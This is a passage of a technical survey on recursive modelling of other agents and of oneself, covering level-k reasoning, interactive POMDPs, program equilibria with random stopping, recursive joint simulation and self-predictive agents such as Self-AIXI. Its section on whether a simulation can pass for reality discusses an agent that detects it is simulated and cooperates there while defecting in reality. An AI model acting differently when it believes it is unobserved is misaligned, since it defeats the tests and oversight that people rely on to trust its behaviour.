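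- 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 from observing at P1,
- 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2 from observing at P2, and
- 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4 from staying put,

so it goes to P2. If the chance that robot 2 could see P2 were above 0.25, robot 1 would do better at P1.

In this method, the agent models others as far down as its knowledge goes, rather than to a depth set by a designer. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's earlier version needed ad hoc mechanisms to break out of cyclic reasoning. They argue that a real agent must run out of knowledge at some level. This is plausible for two robots separated by trees, but it fails for a planner that knows its opponent runs the same code, since the planner can infer from that what happens at every level. Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, exclude this case by assuming that common knowledge, where everybody knows that everybody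 knows and so on, cannot arise in practice. They therefore do not let any model refer back to itself.

Level-k reasoning, which comes from economics, is simpler. A level-0 player follows a rule that doesn't involve predicting the other players, and a level-k player responds as well as it can to a level-(k − 1) player. Whoever builds the model picks both k and the level-0 rule. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define a level-0 agent as one that treats its partner as part of the environment. They stop at k = 2, partly because studies suggest that people seldom reason further.

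*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) includes a variant in which a level-k agent spreads its prediction over all the levels from 0 to k − 1. Suppose players in the two-roads game give every lower level equal weight and break ties by going left. A level-2 player predicts that one of the two lower levels goes left, so it puts the chance of the other player going left at 0.5 and goes left itself. A level-3 player predicts that two of the three lower levels go left, so it puts that chance at 2/3 and goes right. These players are less confident than before, but two players of the same level still choose the same road every time, because neither gives any weight to its own level.

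Interactive POMDPs add uncertainty about the world. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. The agent therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and updates it after each observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the belief to cover the other agent as well. If S is the set of physical states and M_j the set of possible models of agent j, then agent i's belief is a probability distribution over S × M_j. These models may contain beliefs about i, which may contain beliefs about j, without end. Because of this nesting, solutions cannot in general be computed exactly, but they can be approximated as closely as required.

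For this reason Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define a finitely nested version, which *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes as the computable counterpart of the general one. Writing IS(i, l) for the set of states over which agent i has beliefs at strategy level l,

IS(i, 0) = S, and IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1) for l ≥ 1,

where M(j, l − 1) contains the models of j up to level l − 1. The designer chooses l. At level 0, an agent solves an ordinary POMDP in which the other's actions appear as noise. Simple models that involve no reasoning, such as fixed probabilities, can end the recursion earlier.

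Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that such an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. An agent without this limit would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and they compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. In the two-roads game, prediction fails even if the opponent reasons just one level deeper than the planner can model, as the planner's own copy always does.

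*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) also uses a finite hierarchy. It defines intelligence as making valid outcomes likely when they would be rare without intervention. In this account, an agent has a representation r(0) of the world, a representation r(1) of r(0), and so on up to r(k), and can model other agents in the same nested way. No level represents r(k), so the hierarchy is not a closed loop, although Chattopadhyay calls it a "finite self-referential loop". The theorems concern how accurately the simulation identifies the rare valid futures and don't determine how large k should be.

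### What further levels gain and cost

Vidal and Durfee tested the Recursive Modeling Method on a pursuit task. Four predators on a grid try to surround a prey that moves at random, and all five move at once. Every predator uses the same payoff function, which rewards getting closer to the prey and having predators on different sides of it. Each average below comes from at least 20 runs. A node is one payoff matrix that a predator must compute.

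| Method | Nodes per decision | Steps to capture or surround the prey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 1 | never |
| 2 levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| 3 levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| 4 levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective expansion | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Always approach the prey | none | 41.97 |

Adding the second level turns failure into success. The third improves the average by only one step, which may be chance, since Vidal and Durfee report no spread for these averages, and the fourth improves it by five more. The predators share a program but stand on different squares, so they face different choices. A wrong prediction of depth therefore need not lead them all to the same move, whereas it does in the two-roads game.

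Each predator models three others, so the number of nodes roughly triples with every level. Each node has a matrix of 2,500 entries, one for each combination of moves, with five moves available to each of the four predators and four to the prey. A decision therefore takes 10,000 simulated outcomes at two levels and 100,000 at four. If computing a node takes a fraction x of the time needed for a move, the whole hunt takes about as long as 23.4 × (4x + 1) moves with two levels and 17.3 × (40x + 1) with four. Four levels are faster only if x is below about 0.01.

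Selective expansion avoids most of this work. At each step, the predator estimates which node would most improve its choice of action, subtracts a penalty for the time needed to compute it, and stops when no node is worth computing. A deeper model that wouldn't change the action has no value, even if it predicts more accurately. The estimates come from a table of strategies that Vidal and Durfee filled by running three or four levels on random situations, so part of the saving comes from work done in advance.

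Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare levels 0 and 1 on a game with two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. When either of two agents opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. The level-0 agent assumes that the other opens each door with probability 0.1 at every step. The level-1 agent simulates the other's beliefs and planning. After hearing one growl from the left and no door opening, it estimates only a 3.4% chance that the other will open either door next, so its earlier observations are more likely to remain useful.

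With one step to plan, both levels do equally well. With two steps, level 1 does better because it accounts for the other agent also having fewer steps left as the game goes on. With three steps, level 1 also gains from tracking what the other agent has heard. The benefit comes from combining a depth counter with a horizon that shrinks for both agents.

If an agent considers up to M models at each level, planning at strategy level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Each POMDP is hard to solve, and with an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable. Planning takes far less computation when the agents can see the full state and an agent stores its results. In *Interactive POMDP Lite*, predicting the other agent from stored lower-level policies takes time proportional to the number of levels, k. In the two-roads game, the program `plan`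 makes about 2^d calls at depth d if it simulates the copy afresh for each road, but one call per level if it reuses the answer.

### An agent larger than its own hypotheses

Computing time is also a problem when the planner has to learn its world model. The commenter on *World-models containing self-models*, whom the post's author calls Jessica, showed that an agent weighing all hypotheses of up to l bits takes about 2^l times as long to run as any single hypothesis.

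Raising t gives the hypotheses more time but slows the agent by the same factor, so the gap stays at a factor of 2^l. Raising l allows more detailed hypotheses and widens the gap. The commenter relates this to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis. The method is not computable, so it is not one of its own hypotheses. The version with limits on length and time is computable but too slow to be one of the hypotheses it considers.

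A hypothesis can still contain a weaker version of the agent. Suppose the inner agent also weighs hypotheses of l bits but runs each for only t/2^l steps. Its whole computation then takes about t steps, which just fits within the time limit. The agent inside that one has t/2^(2l) steps per hypothesis, and so on until less than one step is left. The time limit therefore limits the depth, and reaching depth d requires t to be about 2^(l·d). Even for l = 20, far too short to describe a real planner, depth 1 takes about a million steps per hypothesis, depth 2 a trillion and depth 3 a quintillion.

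The argument rules out reproducing the agent's computation step by step. A hypothesis might still predict the result by a shortcut, just as you can find the last digit of a huge product without multiplying it out. The post's author replied that a self-model only has to predict an agent as capable as the one using it, and suggested doing this mainly by approximation. The commenter answered that the difference in running time would still be a problem.

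### The two-roads game with language models

Mu and colleagues had pairs of agents built on Meta's language model LLaMA-3.3-70B play what is in effect the two-roads game. In each of 15 rounds, both agents received 5 points if they chose different options and nothing if they chose the same one, so the maximum was 75. Each agent saw only its partner's previous move, and every game started from a clash. The researchers fixed each agent's depth at 0, 1 or 2 and ran each pairing of depths 30 times.

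Pairs of equal depth scored 0 in every run, and so did pairs with depths 0 and 2. Pairs one level apart always scored 75. The scores follow this pattern because agents of even depth switch after a clash and agents of odd depth stay. An agent of depth 0 switches. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays. An agent of depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents that make the same choice clash again.

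Other conditions weakened the effect. When agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option, instead of just its last move, pairs averaged 11.67 points at depth 0 and 12.33 at depth 2. The agents in each pair tended to switch back and forth together until the counts were nearly even, and then sometimes chose different options by chance. With three options and more randomness in the model's output, pairs of equal depth averaged between 40.5 and 58.83 when they saw only the last move. Mu and colleagues changed the number of options and the randomness together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

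They also built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from past moves and responds to that estimate. It scored between 70 and 75 against partners of fixed depth. One version always used the estimate with the fewest past errors, and two copies of it playing each other scored 0 because they revised their estimates in step. Another version chose among the estimates at random, favouring those with fewer errors. Two copies of it averaged 68.17 points, since their separate random draws could lead them to different choices.

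## Stopping the recursion by chance

A planner with a depth counter misjudges its copy because the copy it simulates has a counter one lower than its own. If every call, real or simulated, instead has the same small probability of stopping, the simulated copy runs the same program as the real copy under the same conditions. Its behaviour is then a fair sample of what the real copy may do.

### A program that sometimes acts without looking

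Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, applies this idea to a prisoner's dilemma between programs. Two people each submit a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. One known solution is to cooperate with an exact copy and defect against everything else, but a single extra space in one of the programs breaks it. It would be more robust to run the other program and copy its action, except that two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld's program adds one line to prevent this:

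```
grounded(other):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run other(grounded) and take the same action
```

When two of these programs meet, there are exactly k nested simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)^k. The chance of more than k simulations shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 at ε = 0.05. The innermost call cooperates and every call around it copies that action, so both programs cooperate.

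Unlike a depth counter, this method doesn't limit the length of a run. At ε = 0.05, about one run in 180 takes more than 100 simulations.

Unlike a planner, the program never compares the values of its actions. A planner that took the simulated action as its prediction would defect after every simulation, since defecting gives a higher payoff whichever action the opponent takes. Random stopping ends the recursion, but the program cooperates because it copies the simulated action. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. The innermost call corresponds to the first round.

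### What a defector can gain

Suppose that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A program that always defects gets 5 when the grounded program cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise. Its average is

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is no better than the 3 from cooperating as long as ε ≤ 1/2.

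A program that defects only occasionally does better. Suppose it defects with probability q. The grounded program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and it does so independently of the other program's real action, because the simulated run and the real run use separate random draws. Averaging over the four outcomes gives the deviating program

3 − (1 − 3ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

For small q the last term is negligible, so occasional defection scores higher than constant cooperation whenever ε is above 1/3. At ε = 0.4, a program that always defects gets 2.6, while one that defects one time in six gets about 3.02. Each real defection gains the program 2, and each simulated defection that the other program copies loses it 3. When both are rare they seldom coincide, so the deviating program rarely ends up with the 1 for mutual defection.

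This stricter limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses 4 instead of 5 as the reward for defecting against a cooperator. The q² term then vanishes, and cooperation is stable for ε up to 2/3 whether or not the deviation is random. The note also proves that the grounded program cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

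The grounded program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Filan, in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, calls this sad. Oesterheld replies that an unconditional cooperator may be part of a test. Its author might choose at random between submitting it and submitting a second program, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program facing the first may therefore be inside a simulation run by the second. How much weight this possibility deserves depends on who wrote the opponent, and Oesterheld grants that many entries in a real tournament are simply naive.

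### Is the simulation wasted effort?

Filan also objects that the programs call each other about 1/ε times just to reach cooperation. Oesterheld answers in their interview that a program which recognises its opponent's type could skip the nested runs. It would draw a depth from the same distribution, start with the innermost call's action, and apply each player's response as many times as the depth requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, every response copies the previous action, so the result is cooperation at any depth.

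Even without the shortcut, the programs in this game need only two simulations on average at ε = 1/3, the largest value that keeps cooperation stable. A smaller ε mainly makes the program harder to exploit. A program that always defects gets an average of 2.33 against it at ε = 1/3 and 1.2 at ε = 0.05.

Long runs can still lead to defection when the opponent has a time limit. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that runs its opponent for one second and copies the action, or defects if no answer has arrived. Suppose it plays the grounded program and one second is enough for 50 nested simulations. The two programs alternate in the chain, so only 25 of these are runs of the grounded program, the only one that stops at random. At ε = 0.05, the time-limited program therefore runs out of time and defects in about 28% of games, although it would have copied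 cooperation if it had kept running. A commenter on the post suggests giving every program a budget of computing steps, part of which it can pass to the programs it simulates. This would bring back a counter that falls with every call.

### The two-roads game with a random depth

In the two-roads game, a program can go left with probability ε and otherwise simulate its copy and take the opposite road. A planner would choose the same way if it took one simulated road as its prediction. Let p be the probability of going left. The inner copy runs the same program, so it also goes left with probability p, and

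p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p), which gives p = 1/(2 − ε).

At ε = 0.05, p is 0.513. Two real copies choose different roads with probability 2p(1 − p), so they score 0.4997 on average, compared with 0 for planners with a fixed depth.

The improvement comes from each copy drawing its own depth. A copy goes left if its chain has an even number of simulations and right if the number is odd. With a fixed depth, both copies always choose the same road, but with separate draws they do so only about half the time. The bonus of 0.1 for going left, which made planners with a random base case clash again, does no harm here because taking the opposite road is still the best reply to either simulated road.

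If a program's copies draw separately and each goes left with probability p, their expected score is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. Flipping a fair coin also scores 0.5, without any simulation. The random depth also makes the planner overconfident. A planner that relies on one simulated road predicts a score of 1, but that road matches the real copy's only about half the time, even though the simulated roads have the right frequencies.

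### When simulations multiply

Simulating the copy many times to estimate how often it goes left is an obvious remedy, but with random stopping it can prevent the program from ever finishing.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the condition for the recursion to stop. Let N be the average number of simulations that each call starts directly. The first level then has N simulations on average, the second has N², and so on. If N is below 1, the average total is N/(1 − N). The grounded program has N = 1 − ε, which gives the (1 − ε)/ε found above. If N is above 1, the recursion has a positive probability of never ending.

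Suppose, for example, that a program stops with probability ε and otherwise runs two simulations. Let f(t) be the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. No simulation takes place with probability ε, so f(0) = ε. For larger t, either the program stops at once, or it runs two simulations that must both stay within t − 1 levels. The two draw independently, so

f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)².

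At ε = 0.1, the first values of f are 0.1, 0.109 and 0.1107. The limit x must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x², which has the solutions 1 and ε/(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, f starts below ε/(1 − ε) and cannot rise past it, because the formula returns that value unchanged. The probability of ever halting is therefore ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1, so eight runs out of nine never finish.

The naive planner simulates its copy once for each of the two roads, so it would need ε to be at least 1/2, and would then act without simulating the copy at least half the time. It can avoid this by simulating the copy once and using the answer to score both roads. A planner that took 100 samples of its copy would need ε to be at least 0.99.

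With more than two players, a program can simulate one of the others at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperator gives 1 to everybody, and each defector keeps 2 instead. All three get 3 if they all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 4. Suppose that each program copies a randomly chosen player, and that one player deviates by defecting with probability q. Each of the others will then defect with some probability r, after simulating either the deviator or each other, so

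r = (1 − ε)(q + r)/2, which gives r = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

The deviator gains q and loses 2r, which doesn't pay as long as ε ≤ 1/3.

Simulating one player is enough here because the punishment falls on everyone. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can fine one of them 3, which goes to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell which player to fine, because player 2 may have started it or may be punishing player 3 for a defection deeper in the simulation.

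### One depth for everybody

Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε, and this count T is its depth. If ε = 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, then T = 3. The program then simulates all the players, including itself, on the same sequence with the first number, the first two numbers, and the first three numbers removed, which gives depths 2, 1 and 0 respectively. It chooses its action based on the moves at all three depths.

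Every inner call has a smaller T than the call that makes it, so this program meets the general condition for halting. T differs from an ordinary depth counter in that its starting value is random and a simulated program cannot determine how many levels are above it.

The number of calls still grows quickly. With three players, one program at T = 19 sets off 4^19 − 1 simulations, or about 275 billion, of which only 3 × 19 = 57 are distinct. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average run time is infinite for small ε but becomes finite and polynomial in 1/ε if the programs store their results.

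Because the programs have access to a whole history of simulated moves, they can follow any strategy for a repeated game, including strategies that depend on who defected first. This leads to a folk theorem, which covers any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. For a small enough ε, some set of these programs produces those payoffs, and no player gains by submitting a different program.

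The programs may also have private random numbers, which the others cannot see. If a simulated program uses them, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of its action, and the other programs can punish it. Without this safeguard, a player could defect at random and the simulations would not reveal it.

This takes more coordination than Oesterheld's original program does. The players must agree on a source of random numbers and on ε. If they choose different values of ε, their programs still halt, but Oesterheld says in the interview with Filan that the correspondence with a repeated game no longer holds.

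Sharing the draw helps players who need to act together but hurts players who need to act differently, as in the two-roads game. There, two copies that have no labels and rely only on the shared sequence again run the same deterministic program on the same input. Both have depth T and simulate copies of depth T − 1, so they always take the same road and score 0. They need private coin flips to get back to 0.5.

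### What goes wrong with separate draws

If the programs don't share a random sequence, each can pass its own random numbers to the players it simulates. The programs still halt, but each player now simulates a different history. One player may see Alice defect and punish her, while another sees everyone cooperate and keeps cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the lowest-numbered defectors, up to two, get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 whatever the third does. With a shared sequence, the threat of two lawyers deters everyone from defecting.

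With separate draws, suppose that pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The program bases this choice on a random number from beyond the point where the recursion stops. That number is the same at every depth of a given simulation, so looking at more depths doesn't make the others any more likely to catch a defection. Pirates 2 and 3 each see pirate 1 defect with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. Both hire a lawyer 9/16 of the time, which gives pirate 1 only 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 from defecting or 10 from cooperating. The average is

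9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. Separate draws do support a folk theorem for games in which each payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one player's action, since the punishments then don't have to coincide.

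Sometimes it also helps if only one player simulates. Suppose player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, who receives double the amount. Player 2 can then return 4 and keep 2, or keep all 6. Player 2 submits a program that always returns 4 and simulates nobody, so player 1 can run it any number of times. If player 1 runs the program once and sends the money only if it returns 4, player 2 can profit by switching to a program that keeps all 6 with a small probability q. Player 2's average payoff is then (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is 2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with 2 for always returning 4. If player 1 runs the program twice with independent draws and sends the money only if it returns 4 both times, the average payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This is never more than 2, so player 2 gains nothing by sometimes keeping all 6.

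### Simulating the players together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a device obtains the players' code, simulates their whole interaction, and shows the result to all the real players before they choose.

A single simulation is not enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If only the real players see a simulation, each of them knows that it is a real player and that no one will react to its choice, so it defects. The simulated players can't change this, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

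In recursive joint simulation, the simulated players have the device too. Each time the players use it, it refuses with probability ε, which stops the recursion:

```
history(policy1, policy2):
    with probability ε: below = empty list
    otherwise: below = history(policy1, policy2)
    return below + [(policy1(below), policy2(below))]
```

The last pair in the list holds the real players' actions, and only these determine the payoffs. The earlier pairs hold simulated actions, starting with the innermost simulation.

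Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setting is equivalent to a repeated game that pays out in every round and ends with probability ε after each. The real players have seen k simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)^k, so the action chosen after k simulations has that weight in the expected payoff. In the repeated game, the players reach the round that follows k others with probability (1 − ε)^k, so that round's payoff has this weight. The weights differ only by the constant factor ε, so any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games up to that factor. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality corresponds to the last.

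One strategy that works is grim trigger, which cooperates until the history shows a defection and then always defects. A player who has seen only cooperation is real with probability ε. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting yields 5 if the player is real. Otherwise the players above see the defection and defect too, so the real payoff is 1. Defecting therefore yields 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε on average, while cooperating yields 3, so cooperation is stable for ε up to 1/2. The limit for the grounded program is stricter, at 1/3, because that program behaves like tit for tat and forgives. In a repeated game, a single defection against tit for tat gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in the next, so it is profitable unless 3(1 − ε) is at least 2.

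Joint simulation also helps in the two-roads game if the device labels which simulated player represents which real player. Suppose each player flips a coin to choose a road until one of their shared simulations shows the two on different roads, and from then on takes the road its simulated counterpart took. Real players who have seen k simulations clash only if all k + 1 pairs of coin flips matched, which has probability (1/2)^(k + 1). Averaged over k, the chance of a clash is ε/(1 + ε), and at ε = 0.05 the players score 0.95.

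The equivalence means that the bad equilibria of repeated games also exist here. For example, one player could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues still expect the device to improve outcomes in practice, because each player has to agree to hand its choice to a program that the device can simulate. This holds if refusing would leave the players in the original game and no player is pressured to agree.

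### The view from inside

A player who has just watched m simulations does not know whether it is real or whether other players are watching it. The device refuses with the same probability each time, so the number of levels above the player is independent of the number below. For any m, the player is n levels below reality with probability ε(1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.05, it is real with probability 5%, and there are 19 levels above it on average.

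Philosophers disagree about what probabilities an agent should assign when it may face the same situation several times without remembering the earlier occasions. Kovarik and colleagues avoid most of this dispute because players at different levels have seen different numbers of simulations when they choose, so at most one pair of players in each run has seen exactly m. Most of the competing rules then agree on the probabilities above. One exception gives more weight to runs with fewer decisions, but it would do the same in an ordinary repeated game.

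The player cooperates because others may be watching it and will react to what they see, so the argument also does not require the player to treat its choice as evidence of what a copy will choose. The argument does require the player to care only about what happens in reality, because a simulated player that cared about the payoff in its own simulated world would have the same reason to defect as a real one.

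### Known and uncertain limits

Suppose the device never runs more than three nested simulations and the players know this. It runs the first with probability 0.8, and each later one with probability 0.8 if it ran the one before. The real players then see 0, 1, 2 or 3 simulations with probabilities 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who have seen three simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Players who have seen two are either real or one level below players who will defect whatever they see. Defecting helps them in the first case and loses them nothing in the second, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to players who have seen one simulation, and then none. A known maximum depth is therefore enough to make cooperation collapse from the outermost level inward, even though the actual depth is random.

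Without the maximum, and with the same probability of 0.8 at every level, no player ever learns that it is real. The probability that it is simulated stays at 0.8 whatever it has seen, and grim trigger remains stable. Kovarik and colleagues also let the probability change from level to level. They imagine a human overseer who has to pull a lever for every simulation and will refuse to go on at some uncertain point. With the payoffs above, grim trigger needs a probability of at least 1/2 for one more simulation at every level. If the overseer tires so much that the probability falls below 1/2 for good, players at those levels will defect even though the end is still uncertain, and players further in, who can foresee this, will defect as well.

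Any real machine limits how deeply simulations can be nested, if only because its memory is finite. Players who know the limit and reason backward from it will defect, even if it is a thousand simulations away. Cooperation can survive a known limit in other games that have several equilibria the players value differently. The real players can then reward or punish simulated behaviour by choosing between these equilibria, each of which is stable by itself. A distant limit doesn't affect the grounded program, because the program follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on its place in the chain of simulations.

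### Can a simulation pass for reality?

Joint simulation fails if a player can tell that it is simulated. It could then cooperate in every simulation and defect in reality.

One objection is that a conscious agent could always tell it was not in a simulation, because simulated consciousness is not real. Kovarik and colleagues reply that an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce. They add that the objection would apply at most to advanced agents. Developers routinely test simpler programs in simulations that the programs cannot distinguish from real use, and a programmer could write a program's rules to account for uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation.

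They take the practical difficulty more seriously. In their clearest case, Alice and Bob would each give more to a charity if the other did, and both authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Alice and Bob each submit a program that reads a list of simulated donations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the recursion on her computer and donates what the outermost programs return. If her computer is secure, the programs receive only this list, so they have no information that could reveal which of them are real.

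The task becomes much harder if the programs have to make the payments themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts. Cecile would then need convincing replicas of the banks' systems, including any detail a program might check. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply as the agents interact more with the outside world, and they leave open how far the method can go.

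## Replacing the inner simulation with a learned self-model

The planners described so far find out what an inner copy will do by running it. A planner can instead learn to predict its own actions from its past ones, just as it learns to predict its surroundings. This learned predictor is called a self-model. It takes a history, meaning everything the planner has done and observed so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action.

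### Looking one step ahead

The simplest planner of this kind compares only its present actions and leaves all later ones to the self-model:

```
act(history):
    for each action a:
        repeat many times:
            draw what happens after a from the world model
            for each later step up to the horizon:
                draw the planner's own action from the self-model
                draw what happens next from the world model
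            record the total reward
        value[a] = average of the recorded totals
    return the action with the highest value
```

After each real step, the planner adds its action and observation to the history and updates both models. The function `act` never calls itself, so there is no recursion to stop, even in the two-roads game. It also needs less computation than a full search, which follows about 3 million paths in the earlier example with 4 actions, 3 outcomes and 6 steps. With 100 samples per action, `act` follows 400, but its estimates have some sampling error.

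The planner does a little better than its self-model predicts. Suppose the self-model gives equal chances to two actions worth 4 and 8. It predicts an average of 6, but the planner takes the action worth 8. As the planner repeats this choice, the self-model learns to give it a higher probability, and the predicted value of reaching this situation rises from 6 towards 8. This also improves the earlier decisions that lead to the situation.

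### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, considers every environment that a program can describe. It gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. An environment ν gives a probability for the next percept e (an observation and a reward), given the history h and the action a. AIXI averages these predictions into a single world model,

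ξ(e | h, a) = sum over ν of w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a),

where w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν. It then takes the action with the highest Q\*(h, a), the expected discounted reward if it takes a now and acts optimally under ξ ever after. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, and AIXI has to search the whole future again after each percept.

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this search with a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a second set of hypotheses about which policy it is following. It averages them in the same way,

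ζ(a | h) = sum over π of ω(π | h) × π(a | h),

where ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π. After taking an action, it raises the weights of the policies that gave this action a high probability. If two policies start with equal weights and gave the action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Self-AIXI chooses

the action a that maximises Q(h, a; ξ, ζ),

the expected discounted reward if it takes a now, its surroundings behave as ξ predicts, and its own later actions follow ζ. AIXI's formula has the best possible later actions in place of ζ.

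Some practical systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, work similarly. MuZero trains a network to predict the moves its search selects, then uses the network to guide later searches. Catt and colleagues wanted to give this method a theoretical basis. They prove that, under two assumptions, the value Self-AIXI expects to obtain approaches the value of optimal planning under ξ, on average over the histories Self-AIXI produces.

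The first assumption is that Self-AIXI's real policy is one of its hypotheses about itself. The self-model then becomes accurate, so the best available action is soon worth at most some small amount β more than the behaviour the self-model predicts. This only shows that no single change of action would help much. To show that the whole policy is good, let Δ(h) be the difference between the value of optimal behaviour from h onwards and the value of the predicted behaviour. Then

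Δ(h) ≤ β + γ × (the largest expected Δ after any one action),

where γ is the discount factor. The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", limits the last term. On average, it may be at most 1 + α times the expected Δ after the action the agent really takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives an average Δ of at most

β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

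For γ = 0.9, α must be below 0.11, and α = 0.05 gives a limit of about 18β. Δ shrinks to zero as β does.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the second assumption holds except for some exotic sets of hypotheses. They also compared runnable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two. These results support using the method in practice, but they don't show whether the assumption holds for the ideal agent.

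### One set of hypotheses for the agent and its surroundings

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself only on its actions, and its beliefs about its environment only on its percepts, so it cannot treat its own choice as evidence about its environment. The embedded Bayesian agent of Meulemans and colleagues has a single set of hypotheses, called universes, each of which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. The weighted average of the universes, written ρ, serves as both self-model and world model. When the agent acts, it changes the weights of whole universes, and so may change what it expects to observe.

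Suppose an agent is about to play the two-roads game once, against a program that may resemble it. It gives the four possible universes these weights:

| | Other goes left | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent goes right | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before acting, the agent gives the other player an even chance of going left. Given that the agent goes left itself, that chance rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so it expects a score of 0.2. It expects the same score from going right. With separate beliefs about itself and the other player, each split evenly, it would expect 0.5 from either road. If the other player is a deterministic copy, the actual score is 0, so the single set of hypotheses gives the better prediction, although it doesn't help the agent choose a road.

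The total prediction error, in bits, is on average at most −log₂ of the starting weight of the true hypothesis. If both players go left, this limit is −log₂ 0.4 = 1.32 bits for the joint beliefs and −log₂(0.5 × 0.5) = 2 bits for the separate ones. If they take different roads, the joint beliefs have the worse limit, 3.32 bits. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the real errors may be well below these limits. They also prove that, averaged over universes by the agent's own starting weights, joint beliefs never predict worse than separate ones. A preference for short descriptions always creates some link between the agents, because a world in which two agents share code takes fewer bits to describe.

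*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) argues that the difference between joint and separate beliefs matters less in the long run. It studies an agent that also has one set of hypotheses and plans one step ahead. If the hypotheses are broad enough, joint and separate beliefs each give every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. Enough evidence can therefore lead an agent with either kind of belief to the other's view. In a game played once, the agent can't gather that evidence, so its choice depends on its starting weights.

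### How k steps become 2k

The one-step value for the embedded agent is

Q₁(h, a) = sum over e of ρ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) r(e) + γ V(h, a, e)].

Here r(e) is the reward in percept e. V is the expected discounted reward from then on if the agent and its surroundings both behave as ρ predicts. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards are in that range. The agent compares only the actions it can take now, but it counts rewards from the whole future.

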